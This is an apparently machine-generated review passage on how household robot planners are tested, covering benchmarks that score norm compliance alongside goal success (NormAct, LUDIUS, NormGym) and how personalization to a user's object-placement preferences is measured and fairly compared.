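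Averaging each score over many plans still doesn't show how often a single plan both reaches the goal and respects the norm. One planner might do both in half of its plans and neither in the other half. Another might reach the goal in half of its plans, always by breaking the norm, and stand still in the rest. Both planners score 50% for goals and 50% for norms, but only the first ever produces a plan Ana can use. A third figure, joint success, is the share of plans that reach the goal without breaking the norm. It is 50% for the first planner and 0% for the second.

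### Judging an act and choosing one

Many tests ask a model to judge actions that somebody else has listed. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the need to stay safe. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification for it. The correct action here is to get to dry ground first. The best model at the time got both parts right on 53.7% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Rezaei and colleagues attributed over 70% of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the video.

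Models do much better on simpler questions. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether behavior followed or broke one of five norms. It was right 98.75% of the time from text and 92.5% from images.

A household robot's task is harder because nobody gives it a list of actions that includes the right one or tells it that a norm applies. When Ana says "clear the table", the robot has to work out that a closed door matters. A model could correctly label opening a bedroom door without knocking as rude and still write a plan in which the robot does it.

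Multiple-choice scores also depend on which wrong answers the designer includes. *EgoGapBench* (2026) tested models on 543 EgoNormia questions. When the researchers added an option showing an action visible in the scene, models often picked it and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action did not have this effect.

### Norms that nobody mentions

Zhao and colleagues built NormAct to test what planners choose to do. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In every scene, the robot can reach its goal by breaking a norm, but the researchers checked that at least one plan reaches it while following the norm. In one task, a friend asks the robot to help find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The robot can go in and take the ball or tell the friend where it is.

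The planner receives the request, a first-person picture, a copy with the objects numbered, and a list of actions such as picking something up, knocking or speaking to someone. It returns a sequence of actions with a short explanation of each. Only the actions are graded, so a planner fails if it writes "I should respect their privacy" and then has the robot enter the bedroom.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three prompts. One contained only the request. Another added a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and the last stated the rule itself, such as using the crosswalk. Over all three planners, the results were:

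| Prompt | Norm compliance | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Rule stated | 63.8% | 50.6% |

When the planner was given only the request, 67.4% of its plans reached the goal. It broke the norm to reach the goal in 779 of the 1,650 trials, more than twice as often as it reached the goal while following the norm.

The effect of prompting varied a great deal between tasks. Norm compliance in five of them was:

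| Norm | Request only | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak to someone who is in the way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Stay out of a private room | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Wash a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Wait in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Use the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

A vague reminder was nearly enough to make the planners follow the first norm, so they must already have had the information they needed. For the crosswalk norm, even stating the rule hardly helped, probably because the planners had difficulty finding the crossing or turning the rule into a route.

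Stating a rule can also make a robot less useful. In another task, a lost robot has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of plans that both followed the rule and reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule stated, half of the plans followed it but failed to reach the goal.

An automatic classifier found a similar shift across all the tasks. When the prompt stated the rule, failures to recognize the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These labels are rough, since one of the researchers agreed with only 81% of a sample, even while seeing the classifier's answers.

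### Missing knowledge or missed relevance

A planner that breaks an unstated norm may not know the norm, or it may know the norm but not realize that it applies. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help:

| Added to the request | Goal reached | Norm compliance | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
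| A note from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description was almost as effective as the rule. For the road-crossing task, it gives only one fact, that there is a marked crossing between the robot and its destination. That fact would not help a planner that hadn't learned what crossings are for. So in many of these scenes, Gemini 3 Pro probably had the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it.

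The poor result for general norms is weaker evidence because a search program chose five entries from a database of more than 150,000, and nobody checked whether they were relevant. The planner might have received norms about restaurants when it needed norms about bedrooms.

The descriptions also help the planner more than their name suggests. A person selected the few relevant facts from everything in the picture, and the description for the private-room task even includes an instruction to consider whether to enter. The experiment therefore shows that the planner benefits when someone points out what is relevant, but not whether it had overlooked those facts or had seen and ignored them. Giving the planner a full description of the scene, with nothing singled out, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

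Other research also suggests that models know plenty of common norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviors are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-5's predictions of the average ratings were more accurate than 97.8% of the participants' own ratings. This comparison favors the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the participants were giving their own views. The models also made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted an average of 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, while the participants' average was 6.4. But mistakes like these are too few to explain why planners broke the norm in three quarters of NormAct's trials.

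If the main problem is recognizing which norm applies, a separate component could do that for the planner. The small model that wrote notes for Gemini 3 Pro was an attempt at this. It used the picture and the request to describe what mattered and suggest a norm, and it identified the right one in 67.3% of scenes. However, Zhao and colleagues had trained it on other pictures of the same 11 tasks, so its training covered every norm in the test. It might do much worse on norms outside its training, and a real home has far more than 11 norms.

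### Following rules that the household has stated

LUDIUS, by Kim and colleagues, includes newer models and has 750 scored episodes set in six simulated weeks of household life. Three weeks follow an older couple, an engaged couple and two roommates, with 150 episodes each. The other three have 100 episodes each and cover safety, requests that affect several people, and the customs of a family celebrating Seollal. The robot sees its surroundings, hears what people say and acts through commands, while another language model plays the residents. Where possible, a program checks the outcome, such as who is holding a cup at the end. A language model judges what the robot says, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 46 of 50 sample items.

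The pass rates for five of the models were:

| Model | Three ordinary households | Several people | Safety | Family customs | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.8% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% | 87.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 37.0% | 24.3% |

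The software around a model can greatly affect its score. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the ordinary household episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5% with better tools, memory and instructions. With the minimal interface, it often wrote a reply without using the command to speak, so the residents heard nothing. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model misjudged the situation.

Kim and colleagues distinguish household rules from preferences because a rule applies to everyone who meets its conditions. To pass the test, the robot must follow the rules and still reach the goal, so it can't simply refuse the request. In one example, the household bans the use of speakers after 10 p.m., and at 11:10 p.m. someone asks for the news. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound.

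That standard is sensible, but a single pass mark doesn't show why a plan failed. In an episode from the Seollal week, Emma wants something filling before an exam, and a household rule forbids eating seaweed soup before exams. Kim and colleagues describe eight attempts at this episode. The robot advised against the soup in all of them, but in four it never brought Emma the rice cakes she was supposed to get. In two of those four, it held back food from the family's ceremony, following a rule that Grandma had already waived by saying that everyone could now share the food.

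The models' difficulty with several people comes partly from having to track what each person knows. In the ordinary households, the best models from six developers passed an average of 87.4% of episodes about remembering people's habits and preferences, but only 66.1% of those about what someone knows or believes. In about half of the leading models' failures on the second kind of episode, someone had moved an object without another resident's knowledge, and the robot didn't correct that resident's mistake in time. Mistakes like this matter for norms about other people's belongings and secrets. If Ana thinks Ben has finished with his mug, the robot needs to know whether she is right before it puts the mug in the dishwasher.

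In the reversed-rule test, robots passed again in 56 of the 57 cases they had originally passed, which suggests that the high scores for family customs don't depend on prior knowledge of Korean traditions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used both hands to give an elder something when the family's rule called for it, and only one when the rule was reversed. The one failure came from a robot that searched its memory repeatedly until it ran out of calls, so it doesn't show a preference for the original custom. GPT-4o contributed only one of the 57 original passes, so the test provides little evidence about weaker models.

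However, the robot's prompt always included the household rules, so the test measures whether a model can follow a local norm, not whether it can discover one. In NormGym, where models do have to discover the norm, Li and colleagues found a wide gap between goal completion and joint success. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, but its joint success was only 55.3%, compared with 88% for the best human player on each norm.

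### What makes a rule in a test a norm

In NormGym, the norms are real within the simulation because every violation brings a public punishment. The family in LUDIUS is fictional, so its creators can decide the family's rules. NormAct needs more justification because its prompts don't mention any household rules, so a planner should lose marks only for breaking a norm that people would expect it to know. Zhao and colleagues wrote the norms themselves and don't report asking other people whether they agree, though they say the norms aren't culturally universal. A human reviewer agreed with the scoring program on 238 of 240 outputs, but that shows only that the program applied the rules consistently.

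Washing used dishes is the most doubtful case. The planner controls a hungry character who wants to eat the bread on the table. To comply, the character must also wash the bowl after eating. Some households expect people to wash up immediately, but in others one person does all the dishes after dinner, or everything goes in the dishwasher. All three planners scored 0% on this task without the rule. This could be because they overlooked a shared norm or because washing up immediately isn't one.

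NormAct's main result doesn't depend on this task. Excluding it would raise average compliance from 24.7% to 27.2% with the request alone, and from 63.8% to 65.9% with the rule stated. Also excluding the tasks about running faucets and returning a mop would raise these averages to 31.3% and 69.5%.

The scoring rule may not match the norm, even when the norm is real. In one NormAct task, the robot is thirsty at a friend's house, and the stated norm is not to touch other people's belongings without permission. The scoring rule fails any plan in which the robot picks something up, even if it asked first. A test that scored the handling of Ben's mug this way would fail a robot that picked it up with his permission.

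Other benchmarks do ask people, but often too few people or people who are too similar. Two people checked each EgoNormia question, and all the annotators were from the United States. *NoRA* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) had people review some of EgoNormia's answers, and the reviewers often disagreed with them. In one scene with a lawn mower, the official answer was about cleaning up later and ignored the immediate danger. For *NoRA*'s own benchmark, annotators listed several reasonable actions and then chose one. Their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to choose. People may therefore share a norm about which actions are acceptable but prefer different ones.

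In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) had at least three people label each robot behavior as proper or improper, and used the majority's answer. Suppose that 60% of the population considers some behavior improper. The majority of three people chosen at random would label it improper 65% of the time and proper 35% of the time, so the label would depend heavily on who was asked. Fang and colleagues instead chose annotators with a test, hiring the candidates whose answers best matched a key based on the majority's answers and adjusted by an expert. Some of the annotators' later agreement will result from that selection.

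A majority vote can also make a preference look like a norm. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 1,800 scenes, each with five socially reasonable robot actions, and asked which they preferred. Their choices differed substantially, but the researchers had selected these ten from a group of twenty because their questionnaire answers varied the most. A benchmark that labeled only the most popular action in each scene as correct would penalize other socially reasonable actions.

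To settle the question about dishes, researchers should ask people who share a kitchen, and interview at least two people from each household separately. They could ask each person:

- Do you usually wash your dish straight after eating?
- Do the people you live with think that everyone should?
- Would they be entitled to complain if someone didn't?
- Who could say that it's fine to leave the dish?

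The first question is only about habit. The next two are about expectations, which Bicchieri's definition requires, and the last is about who can waive the rule. The researchers would also need to repeat the survey in each country where they wanted to use the label.

Interviewing two people per household matters because overall agreement can hide house rules. Suppose that researchers survey two adults in each of 100 homes, and half of all the adults say that the others would be entitled to complain. If every home either has a clear rule or has none, housemates will give the same answer. If the answers depend only on each person's own attitude, housemates will agree no more often than strangers:

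| What explains the answers | Both say yes | One says yes | Neither says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House rules | 50 homes | 0 homes | 50 homes |
| Individual attitudes | 25 homes | 50 homes | 25 homes |

Real answers would probably fall somewhere in between. If nearly everyone in nearly every home said yes, NormAct could reasonably require a planner to wash the bowl without being told. Strimling and colleagues' survey collected about 40 ratings for each situation, which is a good number to aim for, but it couldn't reveal house rules because it didn't compare people who live together.

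A benchmark could also reflect annotators' disagreement in its scores. One of Fang and colleagues' measures scores a model's answer by the share of annotators who agree with it, so an answer that 60% agree with earns 0.6. This suits a norm on which people in general are divided, but not a house rule, because what 60% of strangers think has no bearing on whether Ana and Ben expect the robot to wash up. To test a house rule fairly, a benchmark has to state it, as LUDIUS does, or let the robot see how people react when someone breaks it, as NormGym does.

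## Testing plans against a particular person

A robot can follow every norm in Ana and Ben's home and still put half of Ana's shopping where she wouldn't think to look. To score how well a plan suits her, a tester needs evidence of what she wants and a way to measure how far the plan departs from it.

### Four ways to count mistakes

Suppose Ana's pantry has two identical shelves. She puts eggs, bread and tomatoes on the top shelf, then rice and pasta on the bottom one. If picking up an item is one action and putting it on a shelf is another, she performs ten actions. A tester could compare a robot's plan with hers using:

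- placement accuracy, the share of objects in the places she would choose;
- scene edit distance, the smallest number of objects that someone would have to move to turn the robot's arrangement into hers;
- grouping errors, the smallest number of objects that someone would have to move so that the same things are together as in her arrangement, on whichever shelf;
- edit distance between action sequences, the smallest number of actions that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the robot's sequence into hers.

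Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, use the three measures of where things end up. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, use the edit distance between action sequences. For three possible plans, the scores are:

| Robot's plan | Placement accuracy | Scene edit distance | Grouping errors | Action edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
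| Eggs on the bottom shelf | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contents of the two shelves swapped | 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Every item in place, but rice and pasta first | 100% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The plan that swaps two identical shelves has the worst placement accuracy, though Ana may not care about the swap at all. Ramachandruni and Chernova point out that people arranging identical shelves pay more attention to which items go together than to which shelf they go on. The last plan leaves the pantry exactly as Ana would, but turning its sequence into hers requires deleting four actions at the start and adding them back at the end. Xu and colleagues avoid this kind of penalty by ignoring order among interchangeable objects, unless the preference is about order.

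None of these measures records how much a mistake matters to Ana. If the robot forgets to wash a mug, the action edit distance is 1. If it opens the wrong cupboard, puts the mug inside and closes the door, the distance is 3, even if Ana would much prefer a clean mug in the wrong cupboard to a dirty one in the right place.

### Deciding what counts as right

The simplest way to get the right answers for a test is to invent the user. Wu and colleagues did this for TidyBot's scenarios, and nobody can dispute a written persona's preferences. But invented people are more consistent than real ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found a similar problem with chat assistants. When a language model extracted facts about users from their conversations, human raters judged an additional 22% of the facts problematic if the conversations came from real people.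 The most common fault was overgeneralizing, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one request for a translation. A robot that infers a pantry rule from one box of eggs makes the same mistake, and a test with a perfectly consistent persona would reward that inference.

Recording what a real user does avoids this, but the recording also includes her carelessness, as NeatNet's tests showed, and anything unusual about that day. Fashae and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction with their own arrangements from 0 to 100. A benchmark could use such ratings to give less weight to arrangements that their makers found less satisfying.

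Outside raters can judge whether a plan fits the examples a user has given. Wu and colleagues had 40 people from their own institutions compare TidyBot's placements with another method's, and ten people judged each scenario. However, raters who see only the examples given to the robot can't resolve ambiguities in them. If Ana's box of farm eggs is consistent with four rules, a rater can tell whether the robot chose a reasonable rule but can't tell whether it chose the one Ana uses.

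A language model used as the rater can also overrate personalization. In Zhang and colleagues' study, human raters found personalized replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language models gave the personalized replies inflated scores. A robot developer who relied on those scores might see improvement that people wouldn't notice.

The best evidence of whether a plan suits a user is her own verdict, which Kapelyukh and Johns collected for NeatNet. But asking for it takes a lot of her time, and she may accept an arrangement she would never have chosen. A practical test could score most plans against records of her own arrangements and ask her about a sample, especially plans that differ from those records. Her answers would show how many of the differences she minds.

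### Learning preferences that researchers wrote

The Preference-based Planning benchmark (PbP) uses written preferences. *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* introduced it in 2025, and Xu and colleagues tested newer models on the 2026 version. The benchmark has 290 preferences: 75 about how to carry out an action, such as filling a glass halfway, 135 about where to put things or how to handle them, and 80 about the order of tasks, such as washing before cooking. The main experiments use only the last two groups.

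In each case, the model receives three demonstrations from various rooms, then an incomplete instruction in a new scene. The demonstrations may show several habits, so the model has to work out which one applies to the instruction. In one example, the user puts oranges, apples, a banana and a strawberry on the bed, but a DVD and a pen on the table. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Llama 3, a small older model, put all three on the bed, while GPT-4.1 put only the fruit there.

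Xu and colleagues first tested whether models could name the relevant preference, with and without the demonstrations:

| Model and type of preference | With demonstrations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement and handling | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, orderings | 78% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement and handling | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, orderings | 52% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 read a written log of each demonstration, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had to interpret video frames. GPT-5.5's scores therefore show how well a model can infer preferences if it makes no mistakes about what it sees.

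The 82% is the most surprising figure because GPT-5.5 has no information about the user without demonstrations. It must be getting most of these answers from the instruction, the scene and common sense. The prompt also lists all the possible preferences and asks the model to choose one, which makes guessing easier. By comparison, common sense alone placed fewer than half of the objects correctly in TidyBot's scenarios. The demonstrations added just 10 points, so a developer who saw only the 92% could overestimate how well GPT-5.5 learns where people want things.

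Orderings are a better test of learning from the user, because the demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on them by 59 points. A robot may be able to infer from common sense that fruit belongs in the fridge, but not whether Ana would rather clear the table before or after she unpacks.

Xu and colleagues then measured planning error by the edit distance from a reference plan. These are GPT-5.5's average errors:

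| How GPT-5.5 planned | Placement and handling | Orderings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the demonstrations | 6.1 | 21.9 | 14.0 |
| After stating the preference | 2.4 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| With the correct preference supplied | 0.1 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

The reference plans averaged 15.8 actions for placement and handling, and 35.9 for orderings. When GPT-5.5 knew the placement or handling rule, its plans were almost perfect, so nearly all of its errors on those tasks came from failing to work out the rule. With orderings, more than a quarter of the plan needed changing even when the model knew the preference. Some of those changes correct real mistakes, but others may arise because each plan is compared with a single reference, while a preference such as cooking before cleaning leaves open the order of many smaller steps.

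Stating the preference first seems to halve the error, but the comparison favors that method because the prompt for planning directly doesn't mention preferences or list the possible ones. When Xu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer the preference without writing it down, its overall error fell from 16.6 to 10.1. Writing the preference down reduced it further, to just over 8. So most of the benefit came from prompting the model to think about the user's preference at all.

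In PbP, the researchers wrote the preferences and a program generated demonstrations that followed them, so no real users were involved. The results show that a strong model can often recover a consistent preference from clean evidence, but they don't show whether real people's habits are consistent enough for this to work.

### Learning from what real people did

Ramachandruni and Chernova's benchmark, PARSEC, contains arrangements by 72 real people. Each person arranged six sets of household objects in one simulated environment, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The researchers removed some objects from an arrangement, and a model had to put them back using the person's other arrangements, the objects still in place, or both.

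The best of the seven models, ContextSortLM, had a placement accuracy of 0.59. It uses a language model to write rules for each earlier arrangement, then merges the rules into a record that can list several acceptable places for an object. A version of APRICOT that couldn't ask questions scored 0.53, and TidyBot's method, which saw only one earlier arrangement, scored 0.44. NeatNet scored 0.28, though it had little training data for each environment. The three methods that use a language model all ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so they might do considerably better with a current model.

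Some of the difficulty comes from users' inconsistency. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that five real people varied their own fridge arrangements more than two written personas did. In one example, a user puts peanut butter in different places on different occasions, but ultimately wants it beside the bread. A written rule such as "peanut butter goes on the left shelf" would leave out the reason for its placement.

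This looseness limits how high a fair score can be. Imagine that Ana always puts six of her ten groceries in the same places and chooses at random between two shelves for each of the others. Even a robot that knows all this will match only eight of the ten on average. No robot could average more than 80%, and the missing 20% would not reflect any misunderstanding of Ana. PARSEC's 0.59 is hard to interpret without a similar limit for its 72 users, which researchers could estimate by having people arrange the same objects twice.

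Ramachandruni and Chernova also hired 108 raters to judge 36 cases in which four of the models had produced different arrangements. Each rater studied the user's earlier arrangements, marked any of the four new ones that perfectly matched the user's preferences, and ranked all four. For environments with a single column of identical shelves, the percentages of raters who marked each arrangement as a perfect match add up to 133%, so some raters must have marked more than one. About 17% marked none. For grids of identical shelves, 27% marked none, and some of these raters said the user's preferences were unclear.

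The rankings showed few statistically significant differences between models. Raters tolerated most variations, but they objected when a model put irrelevant things in easy-to-reach places or special-purpose places such as a fridge's vegetable drawer. Ramachandruni and Chernova suggest that users tolerate reasonable variation too. That may be true, but people are probably more relaxed about a stranger's fridge than their own, and 36 cases are too few to rule out modest differences between the models.

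### The argument for personalization

Both benchmarks bear on an argument that researchers often take for granted:

1. People differ in how they want household tasks done.
2. These differences matter to them.
3. A robot can learn the differences from evidence that it can realistically collect.
4. Therefore, a robot will serve people better if it adapts to each of them.

PARSEC can support the first premise, and so can the very different arrangements that people made in Fashae and colleagues' study. PbP can't, because the researchers invented the differences in it. But the comparison should also include how much each person's own arrangements vary. If Ana's Monday and Friday arrangements differ from each other as much as hers differ from Ben's, the robot has little to learn about her in particular.

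The differences also depend on the object. For *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people where they kept 15 common objects and how fixed each object's place was. Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets had the most fixed places, and phones, water bottles and notebooks the least. The researchers then trained a model to predict an object's room from the resident's scores on a short personality questionnaire. Compared with always choosing the most common room, the model was 13.2 percentage points more accurate for the objects that moved around most and 0.4 points less accurate for those with fixed places. The test used movements generated by a language model trained on participants' answers, so the gains in real homes could be quite different. Still, personalizing the search probably helps little with objects that have fixed places,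 such as toothbrushes.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In one of Kapelyukh and Johns's experiments, users gave an average of 5.88 out of 10 to an arrangement copied from another person chosen at random, and 9.65 to NeatNet's personalized one. But the task was to sort colored shapes into two lines, so a user who sorted by color could immediately see that another person had sorted by shape. People may care less when a robot puts a jar on the wrong shelf.

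In Li and colleagues' study, participants compared predictions based on personality with predictions based on what most people do, without knowing which was which. They chose the generic prediction more often, even for the objects that moved around most, such as phones and notebooks. Excluding ties, they chose the personality-based prediction 36.3% of the time for those objects and 28.4% of the time for objects with fixed places. Participants may not have minded being treated like everyone else, or a personality questionnaire may be a poor guide to where someone leaves a phone.

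A more direct test would be to show Ana her own arrangement, Ben's and a generic one, without labels, and ask how happy she would be to live with each. If she rates all three about the same, she gains little from a robot that reproduces hers perfectly. She might care a lot about where the eggs go but not mind where most of her other shopping is put.

As for the third premise, PbP shows that models can learn from three clean demonstrations, and PARSEC shows that learning from real arrangements is harder. Neither result shows whether a robot has learned about a particular person. A robot that got 59% of placements right could be relying partly on what most people do, which it could predict without watching anyone.

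The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the benefit is worth the questions, corrections and loss of privacy for the user. For Ana's eggs, one sentence is little to ask. For all the objects in her home, it is better to start from a good generic default and learn her preferences only where people vary and she cares about the result.

### What a fair test compares

To show that a robot has learned about Ana, a tester has to run the robot with her history, without that history, and with someone else's, then compare the scores. Research outside robotics shows that these comparisons can easily mislead.

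Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, studied a language model that sorts news articles into categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user. They replaced each user's history in various ways:

| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, after training with histories | 74.5% |
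| None, after training without histories | 77.1% |

The model scored about 10 points lower when given a random user's history instead of the right user's. Much of the useful information in a history was its topic, and a random user's articles are usually about other topics, so the drop is not strong evidence that the model had learned about individuals. When the researchers supplied only the categories of the earlier articles, without any text, the gap between the right user and a random one was still 86% as large.

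The same thing would happen in a kitchen if the tester replaced Ana's history of putting away groceries with someone else's history of tidying toys. The robot would do worse, but only because a history of tidying toys contains little information about where groceries go. A fair swap would use the history of someone who has handled similar objects in a similar room but has different preferences about them.

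The choice of generic default also matters. Romanova and colleagues' model scored 4.8 points higher with a history than without one, but only 2.3 points higher than a model trained to work without a history. A robot designed to use a history may do badly when it doesn't get one, so the tester should compare the personalized robot with the best available robot that has no information about the user.

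Even in a fair comparison, a system that does better with a person's history than without it may be using only something very general about that person. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, notes that a system can predict someone's ratings better just by learning that they usually give low ones, without knowing what they like. To test for this, Gupta shuffled each person's past ratings among the same items. For coats, shuffling increased the average error of two language models by 0.14 and 0.21 on a five-point scale, so the models had been using the connection between items and ratings. For films, the increases were only 0.02 and 0.03, and the evidence for any effect was inconclusive.

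A tester could shuffle Ana's placements, keeping the number of things on each shelf but changing which things they are. If the robot's score stays the same, it may have learned only that Ana likes to fill the pantry before the fridge, which is useful but not enough for it to put the eggs where she wants them.

The amount of history can also change the result. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models predicted individual people's judgments from examples of their earlier ones. For judgments of harmlessness, one example from the right person was no better than one from somebody else, but eight examples gave an advantage of about 4 points. For helpfulness, the advantage was about 4 points with one example or eight. A household robot will begin with very little history, so its developers should report how well it does after one, three and ten observations.

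The test also needs users who weren't in the training data. Otherwise, the robot may recognize a history and recall the answers that went with it. Romanova and colleagues found that using a user's own history beat using a similar user's by 3.2 points for people the model had seen in training, but by only 0.65 points for new people, too little to distinguish from no advantage. Nearly everyone who buys a robot will be new to it. Ramachandruni and Chernova kept their test users out of the training data, and the methods based on GPT-4 had no training on PARSEC.

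Finally, the test should give credit for every answer the user would accept. Ana could mark all the acceptable places for each object, or the tester could count any place she has used in her recorded arrangements. This makes the task easier for every robot. If Ana accepts four places out of five for the rice, a robot that guesses at random will be right 80% of the time. The tester should therefore score the generic default the same way and measure how much the robot improves on it.

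### An invented test

Suppose that a tester tries a grocery robot on new users and measures its placement accuracy with the user's own history, with another user's and with none. With invented numbers, here are three results it might produce:

| Robot | User's own history | Another user's history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| Second robot | 80% | 80% | 70% |
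| Third robot | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The user's own history improves the first robot's accuracy by 10 points. Another user's history improves it by 4, perhaps because it shows which groceries people tend to keep together. The remaining 6 points may come from information specific to this user.

The 6-point gap between the user's own history and somebody else's may overstate the value of personal details, since somebody else's history can mislead the robot as well as help it. Suppose the robot learns general habits from it that add 7 points, but also makes mistakes that subtract 3, giving the observed score of 74%. The user's own history would add the same 7 points without those mistakes, so its personal details would add only 3 more. The other 3 points of the gap would come from the harm done by the wrong history.

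The second robot also improves by 10 points, but it does equally well with anyone's history, so the test gives no evidence that it has learned anything personal. The third robot has the largest gap between its scores with the right and wrong histories, yet the user would be just as well off if it recorded nothing about her. A company that published only the first two columns could present the third robot as the best at personalization.

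The number of users matters too. If the test included 20 people and five objects for each, the first robot's 6-point gap would be six of the 100 placements, and two people with unusual kitchens could account for all six. The tester should therefore report how many users did better with their own history, and by how much, instead of treating the placements as independent evidence.

### Scoring norms and personal fit together

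A household needs a robot that does well on norms and preferences, but one total would hide which of them it gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues already score the goal and the norm separately in NormAct. A score sheet for Ana's home could keep those scores and add personal fit, measured here by placement accuracy. For two invented planners that put away the shopping and clear the table, it might look like this:

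| Score | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that reach the goal | 96% | 92% |
| Norm compliance | 70% | 95% |
| Plans that reach the goal and follow the norms | 68% | 89% |
| Personal fit with Ana's history | 80% | 76% |
| Personal fit with another user's history | 74% | 75% |
| Personal fit with no history | 70% | 75% |

Planner A has learned more about Ana, but it breaks a norm in nearly a third of its plans. Planner B follows the norms much better. Its generic default is good enough to put most things where Ana wants them, but her history makes almost no difference to its plans. A hard constraint on entering Ben's room might fix much of Planner A's problem, while Planner B needs a better way to learn from Ana.

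Averaging norm compliance and personal fit would give Planner A 75% and Planner B 85.5%, but it would let a better place for the eggs make up for walking in on Ben. If a buyer wants a single recommendation, the tester could instead set a minimum for norm compliance and compare personal fit only among the planners that meet it. The household would have to choose that minimum, and it might accept no uninvited entries but tolerate an occasional unwashed plate.

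The tester should measure norm compliance both with and without Ana's history loaded, because learning her preferences may change how the robot treats other people. For example, if her history shows that she likes a completely clear table, the robot may be more likely to open Ben's door to return his things.

In a shared home, each person also needs a separate score for personal fit. If the robot puts 95% of Ana's things where she wants them and 45% of Ben's where he wants them, the average of 70% describes neither person's experience.

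Ana's personal fit score should cover only the choices that are hers to make. Suppose she would like Ben's mug to be in his room, but his door is closed and the robot leaves the mug outside. Scoring that as a failure to fit her preferences would penalize the robot for respecting Ben's privacy, so the mug's placement should be scored under norm compliance instead.
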